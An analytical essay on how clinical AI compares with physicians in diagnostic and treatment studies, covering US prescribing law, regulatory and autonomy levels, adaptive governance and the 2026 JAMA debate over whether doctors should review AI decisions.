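# When clinical AI outperforms the median physician: evidence, decision authority and adaptive governance

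## What it means for an AI to outperform the median physician, and who decides now

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient information to produce a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a proposed treatment. Some systems read scans, while others use large language models to interpret notes or conversation. In many tests, including a 2026 study comparing a language model with emergency doctors, these systems now match or outperform typical physicians. In the United States, however, licensed humans still make most clinical decisions. Doctors, lawyers and regulators therefore disagree about decision authority, the recognised power to put a clinical decision into effect without another party's approval. They dispute what evidence would justify giving an AI some of that authority and how to withdraw it.

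### Who may renew a prescription

A patient in Texas might have taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for six years. The last refill has run out, the patient's blood pressure is steady, and the patient wants another year's supply. Renewing the prescription is one of the most routine decisions in medicine, but the pharmacist who holds the patient's medication record cannot make it.

The federal prescription requirement comes from the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, which covers drugs that are unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision because of their toxicity, the way patients take them or the "collateral measures" that go with their use. Pharmacies may dispense such a drug only on a licensed practitioner's prescription, and may refill it only if the prescriber has authorised the refill. Lisinopril can raise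 a patient's potassium and, in some people, harm the kidneys, so patients who take it need periodic blood tests, which somebody can review when the prescription is renewed.

States decide who counts as a licensed practitioner. In Texas, according to the Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *Prescriptions*, physicians, dentists, podiatrists and veterinarians may prescribe, and some optometrists may prescribe certain drugs. Advanced practice nurses and physician assistants may prescribe under a written protocol from a supervising physician. Prescriptions there expire after six months or a year, depending on the drug, and the pharmacist must then contact the doctor even if refills remain. New Hampshire and New Jersey also have a one-year limit, according to a table from the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation.

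States have also made exceptions. New Hampshire lets a pharmacist refill a prescription without authorisation when a gap in treatment might cause harm and the prescriber cannot be reached, for instance because the office has closed with nobody on call; for long-term drugs the supply may not exceed 90 days. Most states also permit agreements under which a prescriber delegates some work to a pharmacist. LibreTexts' *Prescription for change* gives the example of diabetes, where the pharmacist can typically start, adjust or stop drugs and order the laboratory tests. Legislators have thus long divided decision authority by drug, length of supply and degree of supervision. The Texas list includes no software, but a state that wanted to add some could give it authority over only some medical decisions.

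### The median physician and other comparators

The median physician is the one in the middle when a group is ranked by performance on a given task. An AI that outperforms this physician may still do worse than nearly half the group. The median can also differ a good deal from the average. If five doctors each diagnose 100 cases and get 60, 62, 80, 82 and 84 right, the median is 80, but the two lowest scores pull the average down to 73.6. An AI that gets 76 right therefore beats the average but not the median. If a study reports only the group average, readers can't tell whether the AI outperformed the median physician. The ranking also applies only to the task tested, because the median reader of chest X-rays may be well above or below the median at choosing a dose.

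Outperforming the best specialist is harder than outperforming the median physician. A meta-analysis of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues, summarised in *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between AI models and non-expert physicians, but the models were 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Those models are long out of date, and so is the size of the gap, but the same results supported opposite conclusions depending on which physicians the models were compared with.

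Most patients cannot choose the best specialist, so what they gain or lose from an AI depends on how it compares with the clinician they could actually see. That may be a general practitioner with ten minutes to spare, or they may have to wait months to see anyone. Researchers compare AI with the care patients would otherwise get less often than one might expect. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review, three compared the AI with non-specialist physicians or nurses. Five compared it with specialists, and eight only with a reference standard (the best available evidence of each patient's true condition).

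### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers usually report two numbers in these comparisons because a single accuracy figure can hide what matters. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If 10 of 100 patients have the disease, a test that flags 9 of them and clears 81 of the 90 healthy patients has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It also flags the other 9 healthy patients, so half of the 18 people it flags are healthy.

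Whether AI outperforms physicians can depend on the measure used. In a study by Cao and colleagues, included in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, the AI found 70 of 76 patients who had the condition, while local radiologists found 25. Among 3,629 people without it, the AI raised 198 false alarms and the radiologists 25. The radiologists were therefore more accurate overall, at 98% compared with the AI's 94%, even though they missed two thirds of the patients with the condition. The AI found 45 more patients but raised 173 more false alarms, or about four for each extra case found. Whether that counts as outperforming depends on the harm from a missed case and what a false alarm leads to. The extra false alarms seem worth accepting for a fatal disease with a cheap confirming test, but not if the next step were surgery.

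Berg and colleagues, in the same review, reported a less favorable result for the AI. A radiologist found all 56 patients with the condition and raised 90 false alarms, while the AI found 53 and raised 148. The review lists the AI as "noninferior", citing a statistical test that found no significant difference, but this uses the word loosely. Strictly, non-inferiority means that a new method has been shown to be worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance, and failing to detect a difference does not show this.

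A comparison between an AI and doctors is meaningful only when both evaluate the same cases with comparable information and time, according to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*. An AI that reads selected, clean images has an easier job than a doctor in a busy clinic.

### The clinician who uses AI

The comparisons so far have been with physicians working unaided, but clinicians increasingly use AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput et al., 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 invented patients, with and without recommendations from an AI. An automated grader calibrated against physicians' ratings judged that 50.5% of the unaided plans fully followed clinical guidance, compared with 70.0% of those written with AI. The improvement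 came largely from physicians leaving fewer things out. Most of the team came from Google, and the study tested Google's models. Plans that follow guidance also do not necessarily improve patients' health. The paper cites a trial in real primary care in which an AI assistant improved documentation and treatment plans but produced no statistically significant fall in treatment failure within 14 days.

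*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the only comparison worth making is between physicians with AI and physicians alone, and that contests between AI and physicians feed a misleading story about replacement. That seems right for deciding whether to buy doctors the software, but the comparison is less useful for deciding who should have authority over clinical decisions. If doctors with AI outperform doctors without it, the AI alone might do better still, because doctors make some of its answers worse, or it might do much worse, because doctors catch its mistakes. To distinguish these cases, a study has to compare the AI alone with doctors using it, on the same patients.

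Patients also appear to care which physicians an AI is compared with. In the survey experiment in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a clinician's presence made respondents about 18 percentage points more likely to choose a medical visit. An AI that performed as well as a general practitioner raised the likelihood by 19 points, and one that outperformed a specialist raised it by 32 or 33. However, the respondents were choosing between hypothetical visits and took the AI's performance as given, whereas real patients have no guarantee of it.

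### From information to autonomy

An AI's performance is separate from its authority, so an AI can perform well and still have little authority. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, a proposal for licensing clinical AI, has usable definitions of four levels of authority. The table restates them and applies each to the lisinopril renewal.

| Level | What the AI does | The renewal |
|---|---|---|
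| Informational AI | Supplies data, literature or administrative information, without suggesting a clinical action | Displays the guideline on blood pressure treatment |
| Advisory AI | Suggests a diagnosis or action, which a clinician then accepts or rejects | Proposes twelve more months; nothing reaches the pharmacy until the doctor signs |
| Supervised autonomous AI | Carries out a clinical action while a clinician watches and can intervene | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy; the doctor can stop it |
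| Autonomous AI | Decides and acts on individual cases without a clinician reviewing each one | Sends the renewal; no doctor looks at this patient's case |

The largest step is from advisory to supervised autonomous AI, because it changes what happens when the doctor does not act. If the doctor is called away, a renewal proposed by an advisory system is not issued, whereas a supervised autonomous system's renewal goes through. The bill's wording for the top level is "without the necessity of human supervision or intervention for each distinct case", which leaves room for other kinds of checks. Human review is a clinician's check of an AI decision. It can happen before the decision takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (retrospective review), and an autonomous AI could work under retrospective review of a sample of its cases. An override occurs when a clinician replaces the AI's decision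 with a different one.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) divides AI autonomy differently, into three levels. At the second, a clinician still reviews the AI's output before any clinical action, and at the third, the AI is fully autonomous with minimal oversight. There is no separate level for an AI that acts while a doctor watches. Labels are also a poor guide to practice. If a doctor signs sixty proposed renewals an hour without reading them, the AI is close to autonomous even though it is officially advisory.

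### Four sources of clinical authority

In the United States, an AI renewing the lisinopril prescription by itself would be subject to four separate sources of authority, and permission from one does not bind the others.

State licensing law comes first because it determines who may practise medicine, and Texas has added AI to it. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, a health care practitioner may use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations, if the practitioner acts within the scope of a licence, no other law forbids the use, and the practitioner reviews all records created with AI in line with Texas Medical Board standards. The practitioner must also tell patients about the use of AI. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and an agency may suspend or revoke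 a licence after three or more violations of the chapter.

These conditions don't depend on how accurate the AI is. An AI that made half as many errors as the median physician would need the same review as one that made twice as many. Beyond the reference to the Board's standards, the conditions also don't specify how long or how closely the practitioner must look. Even so, Texas is fairly permissive. Nevada has prohibited AI from providing mental health care that would count as professional practice if a person provided it, according to the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

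Federal device law regulates the software as a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exclusion. One criterion, which the law firm Covington quotes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on it. In effect, the exclusion covers part of the advisory level and nothing above it. FDA clearance lets a company sell a device for a stated use, but it does not make the device a "practitioner licensed by law", and the pharmacist still needs a prescription from one.

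A surgeon needs a hospital's permission to operate there, as well as a state licence. Each hospital decides which clinicians may treat its patients and which procedures they may perform. It also decides which software to install, and can require a doctor's signature where the law does not.

Under malpractice law, an injured patient can sue a clinician whose care fell below what a reasonably careful peer would have provided. That standard is closer to the care of an ordinary practitioner than to that of the best specialist. The law applies only after an injury, but the prospect of a lawsuit affects what doctors will sign and what insurers will cover. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, from the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT, describes the state's review and disclosure duties for doctors and warns about the penalties.

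### Scenarios, forecasts and rules that can change

Any proposal to change these arrangements depends on some view of where the technology is going, which can be a forecast or a scenario. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "By 2030 ten states will let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor's review." A forecaster can give this claim a probability, and anyone can check it in 2030. A scenario is a possible future to prepare for. A planner might suppose that ten states have made this change, then work out who would notice if the AI began to miss kidney failure and who could stop it. A scenario that never happens can still be useful if it reveals a rule that would fail under those conditions.

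Adaptive governance is a set of rules that grant an AI authority in steps and widen, narrow or withdraw that authority as evidence arrives. Each step depends on an evidence threshold, which is a result set in advance that the AI must reach before its authority grows, or that triggers the withdrawal of that authority.

Rules of this kind don't require a correct forecast, but somebody has to choose the thresholds. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, sorts medical language models into four levels of autonomy and specifies what evidence would be sufficient for each, which earlier autonomy scales had not done. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends that developers ask what evidence is sufficient for the next level of action and which errors are disproportionately dangerous, instead of whether a system is intelligent enough.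 For the lisinopril renewal, the question about errors has a fairly clear answer. An AI that overlooks a dangerous potassium result may put the patient in hospital, while one that unnecessarily refers a healthy patient to the doctor causes only an extra phone call. A threshold that counted both errors equally would obscure the dangerous ones.

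## The 2026 emergency-department study: an AI model compared with physicians

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared AI with physicians in six experiments, the last on real patients from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when a nurse decides how soon a patient needs to see a doctor, the AI named the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of patients. Two physicians working from the same information did so for 55% and 50%. Many of the researchers work at Harvard Medical School, Stanford or Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Harvard teaching hospital that supplied the emergency cases.

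The first five experiments tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and the emergency experiment tested its successor, o1, released that December. Both are far behind current models, so the results probably understate how well AI can now diagnose from a written record. Their implications for decision authority depend more on the design of the comparison than on which model it tested.

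### Five experiments on written cases

Most of the experiments tested differential diagnosis, which means producing a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The physicians were attendings, who are fully qualified, or residents, who are still in specialist training. Their scores in these five experiments came from earlier studies that used the same cases. Several of the comparisons include GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

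| Experiment | Cases | Clinicians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | 143 | Physicians in an earlier study, on 101 of the cases | Right diagnosis on o1-preview's list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%; more accurate than the physicians |
| Written reasoning about virtual patients | 20, each in four stages | Attendings and residents | Perfect marks for 78 of 80 answers by o1-preview, 28 of 80 by attendings and 16 of 72 by residents |
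| Next steps in a patient's care | 5 | 92 physicians, half of them with GPT-4 | Median score 89% for o1-preview, 41% for physicians with GPT-4, 34% for those with conventional resources |
| Diagnosis in cases that nobody has released publicly | 6 | 50 generalists, half of them with GPT-4 | Median score 97% for o1-preview, 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those with conventional resources |
| Probability of disease before and after a test | 5 | 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | o1-preview modestly better than GPT-4; clinicians' estimates much more scattered |

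The widest gap in median scores was on next steps in care. The physicians without GPT-4 could still search the internet and consult their usual reference works, so a lack of normal tools does not explain the gap. But there were only five cases, and the graders saw only o1-preview's answers, so they presumably knew they were grading an AI's work.

According to the abstract, the model outperformed physicians in every experiment, but two of the detailed results are weaker. On the six unreleased cases, o1-preview's estimated lead over physicians with conventional resources was 20.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9), which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. o1-preview also had no significant advantage in listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, conditions so dangerous that a doctor should consider them even when they are unlikely. Given only the triage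 information on the virtual patients, it listed a median of 92% of these, not significantly more than attendings, residents or GPT-4. With 18 cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in either direction, so it doesn't establish non-inferiority either.

Memorisation of the published cases seems unlikely to explain much of the result. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before that date and 73.5% on later ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. It also could not have found the six unreleased cases online.

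### The emergency patients

The sixth experiment deserves the most attention because nobody had edited its cases for teaching. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, describes 80 patients drawn at random from a two-week period, all admitted to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. The published analysis covers 76 patients.

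The researchers took text from each patient's record at three points. The triage text included the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. The second text, from after the emergency doctor had seen the patient, contained that doctor's examination findings and reasoning, laboratory results and imaging reports. The third text, from admission, included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. By then, both the AI and the physicians in the comparison had a good deal of other clinicians' diagnostic work to read.

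Two internal medicine attendings and two models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses at every point. Two other attendings, who also co-wrote the study, determined the true diagnosis from each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and then scored every list from 0 to 5. A 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis, and a 4 meant it contained something very close. The table shows how many of the 76 patients' lists scored 4 or 5, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

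| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The study found significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, its lead over the better physician had fallen to two patients.

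Software had put all the lists into a common format so that the scorers couldn't tell who had written them. When asked to guess, one scorer answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, more than nine in ten of that scorer's guesses were right. The other scorer almost never guessed. So the blinding worked for most lists but probably not all. The two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time.

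Two physicians are too few to establish a median, and these two were internists reading records, not emergency doctors treating patients. I think the selection of patients is a bigger problem. The hospital had admitted all of them, so the sample included nobody the emergency department had examined and sent home. The experiment therefore can't show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. That error rate matters because a triage system with real authority would assess such people all day.

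Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency decisions often depend less on the diagnosis than on who needs care first, where to send them and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey makes a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. He objects to a press release that described the model as outperforming doctors in "emergency room decisions". The model made no decisions and only offered second opinions on patients whose care was already over.

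### MAI-DxO: choosing the questions and the tests

A doctor seeing a new patient must decide what to ask and which tests to order, without a finished record to read. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this skill, built at Microsoft from 304 NEJM cases. Each simulated consultation opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. The researchers count a score of at least 4 as correct, reasoning that treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. They also calculate the cost, at $300 per visit plus a US health system's listed price for each test.

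Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors on a panel. One keeps the list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth vetoes expensive tests of little value, and the last checks the others' work.

| | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
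| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. At the cheaper setting, the panel added little to o3's accuracy but cut the cost by more than two thirds. *Science* published the peer-reviewed study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached 83% in that version, against 22% to 36% for generalist physicians. Yesil, a physician, credits the underlying language models with most of the gain, which fits the preprint's numbers.

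Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that physicians in the preprint study had restricted access to textbooks and other resources they would use at work. The published study included an open-book arm to address this. Even the top of the physicians' range, 36%, is less than half of MAI-DxO's score, so restricted access explains only part of the gap.

The objection to the choice of cases is harder to answer. NEJM picks these patients because they are baffling, and a generalist who met one would normally call in specialists. The alternative to the AI is therefore a hospital team that may spend a week on the case, rather than a generalist working alone. The result is impressive as a test of diagnostic ability, but it provides little evidence of how the AI would perform in routine general practice.

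The saving may not carry over to other systems either. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. In Microsoft's simulation, o3 on its own cost about 2.6 times as much as the physicians. An AI without something like the panel's veto on poor-value tests may rely on a lot of testing for its accuracy.

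### MIRA and AMIE

MIRA is an AI agent, meaning it works through a case in steps and chooses its next action. Its evaluation covered 574 emergency cases and compared the agent with physicians on 311 of them (54%). Only those 311 cases can support a claim that the agent outperforms physicians, though the other 263 may show how often it was right.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tested MIRA-v2, whose name suggests it succeeds an earlier system, by measuring how many of the blood tests in patients' hospital records it would also have requested. Over 546 cases, MIRA-v2 requested 43.9% of those tests when it ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 5 and 35.7% when it ran on another, GLM-5. A permission granted to "MIRA-v2" would therefore have to specify the underlying model. The measure also rewards agreement with what doctors ordered, so an AI gains nothing by leaving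 out a test that the patient never needed.

Google's AMIE is an AI system that converses with patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures. Text chat suits a language model better than it suits most doctors, who are used to seeing and hearing the patient.

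Google has since tried AMIE on real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), people with urgent concerns at an academic primary care practice chatted with AMIE, which took their history and suggested possible diagnoses. AMIE and the practice's physicians produced differential diagnoses and management plans of similar overall quality, though AMIE had only the chat to work from and could not see the patients' records. AMIE had clearly outperformed physicians in tests with actors, but it did not do so with these patients. Similar quality in one practice falls far short of showing that an AI could run the clinic. The researchers present the study as a test of feasibility and ask for larger comparisons.

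### Examination and missing information

None of these systems can physically examine a patient. When o1 had examination findings, a clinician had examined the patient and written them down. MAI-DxO got its findings from the gatekeeper, and AMIE had none. Brodeur and colleagues add that a doctor hears how distressed a patient sounds and looks at the scans directly, while their study gave both the AI and the physicians only text. These limits matter more for some decisions than for others. An AI renewing lisinopril needs a blood pressure and a potassium result, which both arrive as numbers, but an AI deciding whether someone with abdominal pain can go home needs a person to examine the patient, or some substitute for that examination.

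Information is also easier to get in a simulation than in a hospital. When someone orders a test that the original NEJM case did not include, Microsoft's gatekeeper generates a plausible result. This is sensible, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers flagged only eight as potentially problematic. But every test result in the simulation arrives immediately, whereas in an emergency department the scanner may be busy for two hours and the patient may not remember which drugs they take.

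At triage, when the least information was available, o1 led both physicians by more than it did at admission. It still failed to list the right diagnosis for a third of the patients at triage, which is poor in absolute terms, while the two physicians failed for nearly half or more. These results can be compatible with those of a study of 21 models led by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Labmate Online's *LLMs fall short in differential diagnosis if in initial low-data clinical consultations* (2026) reports that those models could reach correct diagnoses with full data but struggled early in a consultation. The comparison with physicians is relevant to choosing between an AI and a doctor, but the absolute failure rate matters more when deciding whether anyone should act on a triage diagnosis without further checks.

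*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), a newer test, compared nine AI agents with four attending emergency physicians on real emergency patients with chest pain. The agents had to gather information themselves. Unlike most of the other comparisons, the study counted dangerous misses. The best agent had a dangerous-miss rate of 22.4%. Physicians A and B had rates of 26.1% and 25.6%, lower than those of five of the nine agents, while Physician C's rate was 50%. The agent chosen for a direct comparison had a rate of 43.5% on the patients Physician A had assessed.

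A hospital could therefore find support in the same study for preferring an agent to Physician C and for preferring Physician A to an agent. The physicians also wrote their diagnoses in the terse style of their emergency department, while the agents wrote fuller lists, which may have lowered the physicians' scores. These results make it harder to assume that newer models have extended o1's lead. Good emergency doctors were still close to the best agent and ahead of most agents on a task where the AI had to gather its own information and the score reflected danger.

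### Better diagnoses and better care

Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that better process measures need not mean better care. A process measure records something clinicians do along the way, such as listing the right disease, rather than the outcome for the patient. For the list to improve that outcome, clinicians have to believe it, order the confirming test and start an effective treatment early enough to matter.

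The emergency results show how a better list of possible diagnoses could fail to help patients. The physicians caught up a good deal between triage and admission, so part of o1's advantage was reaching a diagnosis sooner. An earlier diagnosis might greatly help a patient with sepsis or a heart attack, but it may make no difference to a patient with pneumonia who would have received the same antibiotic anyway. Brodeur and colleagues did not measure which patients would have fared differently. In the primary care trial, an AI assistant improved treatment plans without significantly reducing treatment failures, which is a warning that better clinical decisions may not lead to better outcomes.

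Sometimes, though, a diagnosis changes the treatment. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) opens with a patient who has a blood clot in the lung, improves and then gets worse. The medical team suspects that the drug is failing. Using the patient's records, an AI model identifies heart inflammation linked to a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as a possible cause, and this proves correct. A team that didn't consider lupus would keep adjusting the wrong drug.

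A fair reply to Ranji, though I find it only half convincing, is that asking AI alone for proof of better outcomes looks like a double standard if it passes the same kinds of test as doctors with higher marks. Medicine rarely demands such proof from individual doctors. They qualify through examinations and supervised practice, and few hospitals could say whether a particular internist's patients live longer than a colleague's. But a doctor's examination results come with years of supervised work, and a fault in a widely used AI affects many more patients than one doctor's bad habit. Brodeur and colleagues don't make the double-standard argument themselves. They want prospective trials, which follow patients from the start of care, and want them soon because diagnostic errors and delays are already doing harm.

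*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, found another gap between an AI's ability and its benefit to patients. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some consulted one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The chatbots alone correctly identified where to seek care in 56.3% of cases, compared with under 44.2% for people using them.

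The participants often left out details that the chatbot needed, and often failed to recognize the right suggestion when the chatbot gave it. An AI with authority to act would remove the second problem, since the patient would no longer have to choose among its suggestions, but it would still depend on what the patient told it.

The Oxford study's results may not apply to all medical AI, because it tested chatbots from 2024 that were not designed to take a medical history, and its participants were not actually ill. AMIE provides some evidence that the design matters, since its developers built it to conduct the conversation and it performed well with real patients. The study still shows that a chatbot's score on a complete written case can't be used to infer how useful it will be to someone typing symptoms at home.

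### Fewer errors, more harm

A hospital could test its physicians and an AI on the same patients and score each missed serious diagnosis by the harm that follows.

| | Serious diagnoses missed | Average harm per miss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| AI | 8 | 3 | 24 |

The AI makes 20% fewer errors but does 20% more harm. With eight misses, it would match the physicians' total harm only if its average harm per miss fell to 2.5. An AI could make fewer errors but do more harm if it were very good at spotting slow, rare diseases in a long record but tended to overlook heart attacks in patients who describe their symptoms in unusual ways.

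The scale in the emergency experiment could not reveal such a pattern, because missing shingles lowers the score as much as missing a torn aorta. The count of cannot-miss diagnoses in the virtual patients comes closer to revealing it, and o1-preview had no significant lead over attendings on that measure. The chest-pain study comes closer still, and its results varied widely among both agents and physicians.

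This is no reason to expect AI errors to be more harmful than physicians' errors. An AI could just as easily make more mistakes but few grave ones. The example also leaves out false alarms, and scoring harm requires judgement, since somebody must decide how many needless scans are as bad as one late cancer diagnosis. A regulator could avoid scoring every harm by requiring the AI to be more accurate than the physicians and to miss no more diagnoses than they do from an agreed list of dangerous conditions.

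### Patients whom an average can hide

Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, told the Science Media Centre that the emergency study included no analysis of where or for whom o1 fails. The model's errors might fall mainly on elderly patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms without changing the overall 67% figure.

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital, 100 of whom need an interpreter. The physicians diagnose 80% of each group correctly. The AI correctly diagnoses 90% of the 900 patients who don't need an interpreter, but only 60% of the 100 who do, because the notes it reads lose detail in translation.

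| | 900 patients without an interpreter | 100 patients with an interpreter | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| AI correct | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 870 (87%) |

Although the AI is seven points ahead overall, a hospital that replaced its physicians' diagnoses with the AI's would double the errors among patients who need an interpreter, from 20 to 40. A study of 76 patients could hardly detect this increase. If a tenth of them needed an interpreter, that group would have about eight people, and one diagnosis would change the group's score by more than 12 points.

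Averages also hide such differences in real data. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, the new system, Decision2Care, requested 49.7% of the blood tests in the patients' records, compared with MIRA-v2's best result of 43.9%. Decision2Care requested 79.7% of the tests for pneumonia, compared with 39.4% for MIRA-v2, but only 16.6% for appendicitis, compared with 40.1%. Some of the missing tests may have been unnecessary, but anyone choosing between the two systems for patients with abdominal pain would want to see the appendicitis figure before the average.

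A hospital that knows about such a gap can still use the AI for some patients. In the interpreter example, it could have the AI diagnose the 900 and physicians diagnose the 100, which would give 890 correct diagnoses, more than either would reach alone. Before handing over any authority, it would need results for each group from a study that included several hundred patients in the smaller one.

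## The JAMA dispute over whether doctors should review AI decisions

Texas lets doctors use AI only if they review its work, on the usual assumption that review makes care safer. In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay disputing that assumption, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Penn research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs the virtual clinic company Curai Health. They argue that AI working alone will soon provide better care than doctors do, with or without AI's help. If they are right, requiring a doctor to approve every AI decision would harm patients.

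### The essay's four premises

The first premise is that AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Most of the evidence comes from written cases or actors playing patients, as with MAI-DxO and AMIE, but some is closer to ordinary treatment. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that an AI system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, made optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1% of 461 real cases, compared with 67.1% for physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a randomised trial from 2023 in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based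 AI. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. This trial is probably the essay's best evidence because it involved real treatment, though it covered only one drug, whose dose depends largely on one measurement.

Emanuel and his co-authors admit exceptions. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they accept that radiology works best with doctors and AI together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. They also acknowledge a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat the AI.

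The second premise is that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose some of their own skill (deskilling). The prediction that AI will improve seems sound, since the models in most of these studies are already out of date. The evidence that doctors are getting worse is much weaker.

The third premise matters most for decision authority. The essay argues that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two combined, so a doctor who corrects the AI will probably make its results worse. Emanuel explains in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) that the better the AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is mistaken. The essay also cites chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams. One weakness of the comparison is that a chess program has complete information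 about the position, but a medical AI may have a record that omits half the patient's drugs.

The last premise is a forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". Systems that are ready may still not be permitted. Emanuel told Southwick that regulators had not yet decided when such systems may treat people, and that nobody had settled who is liable for their mistakes or how to pay for their work. He said these gaps are holding back the real-world studies that could test the forecast.

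Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has also invested in Curai Health, and both companies could gain if regulators let AI treat patients without doctors. *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* discloses his investment in a primary-care start-up, co-founded by his son, where doctors supervise AI assistants, so he also has money in the kind of arrangement the essay criticises. In response to complaints about these financial interests, the oncologist Vinay Prasad says that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and that he would welcome a rebuttal by someone without a conflict. The interests are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but most of its evidence comes from other researchers.

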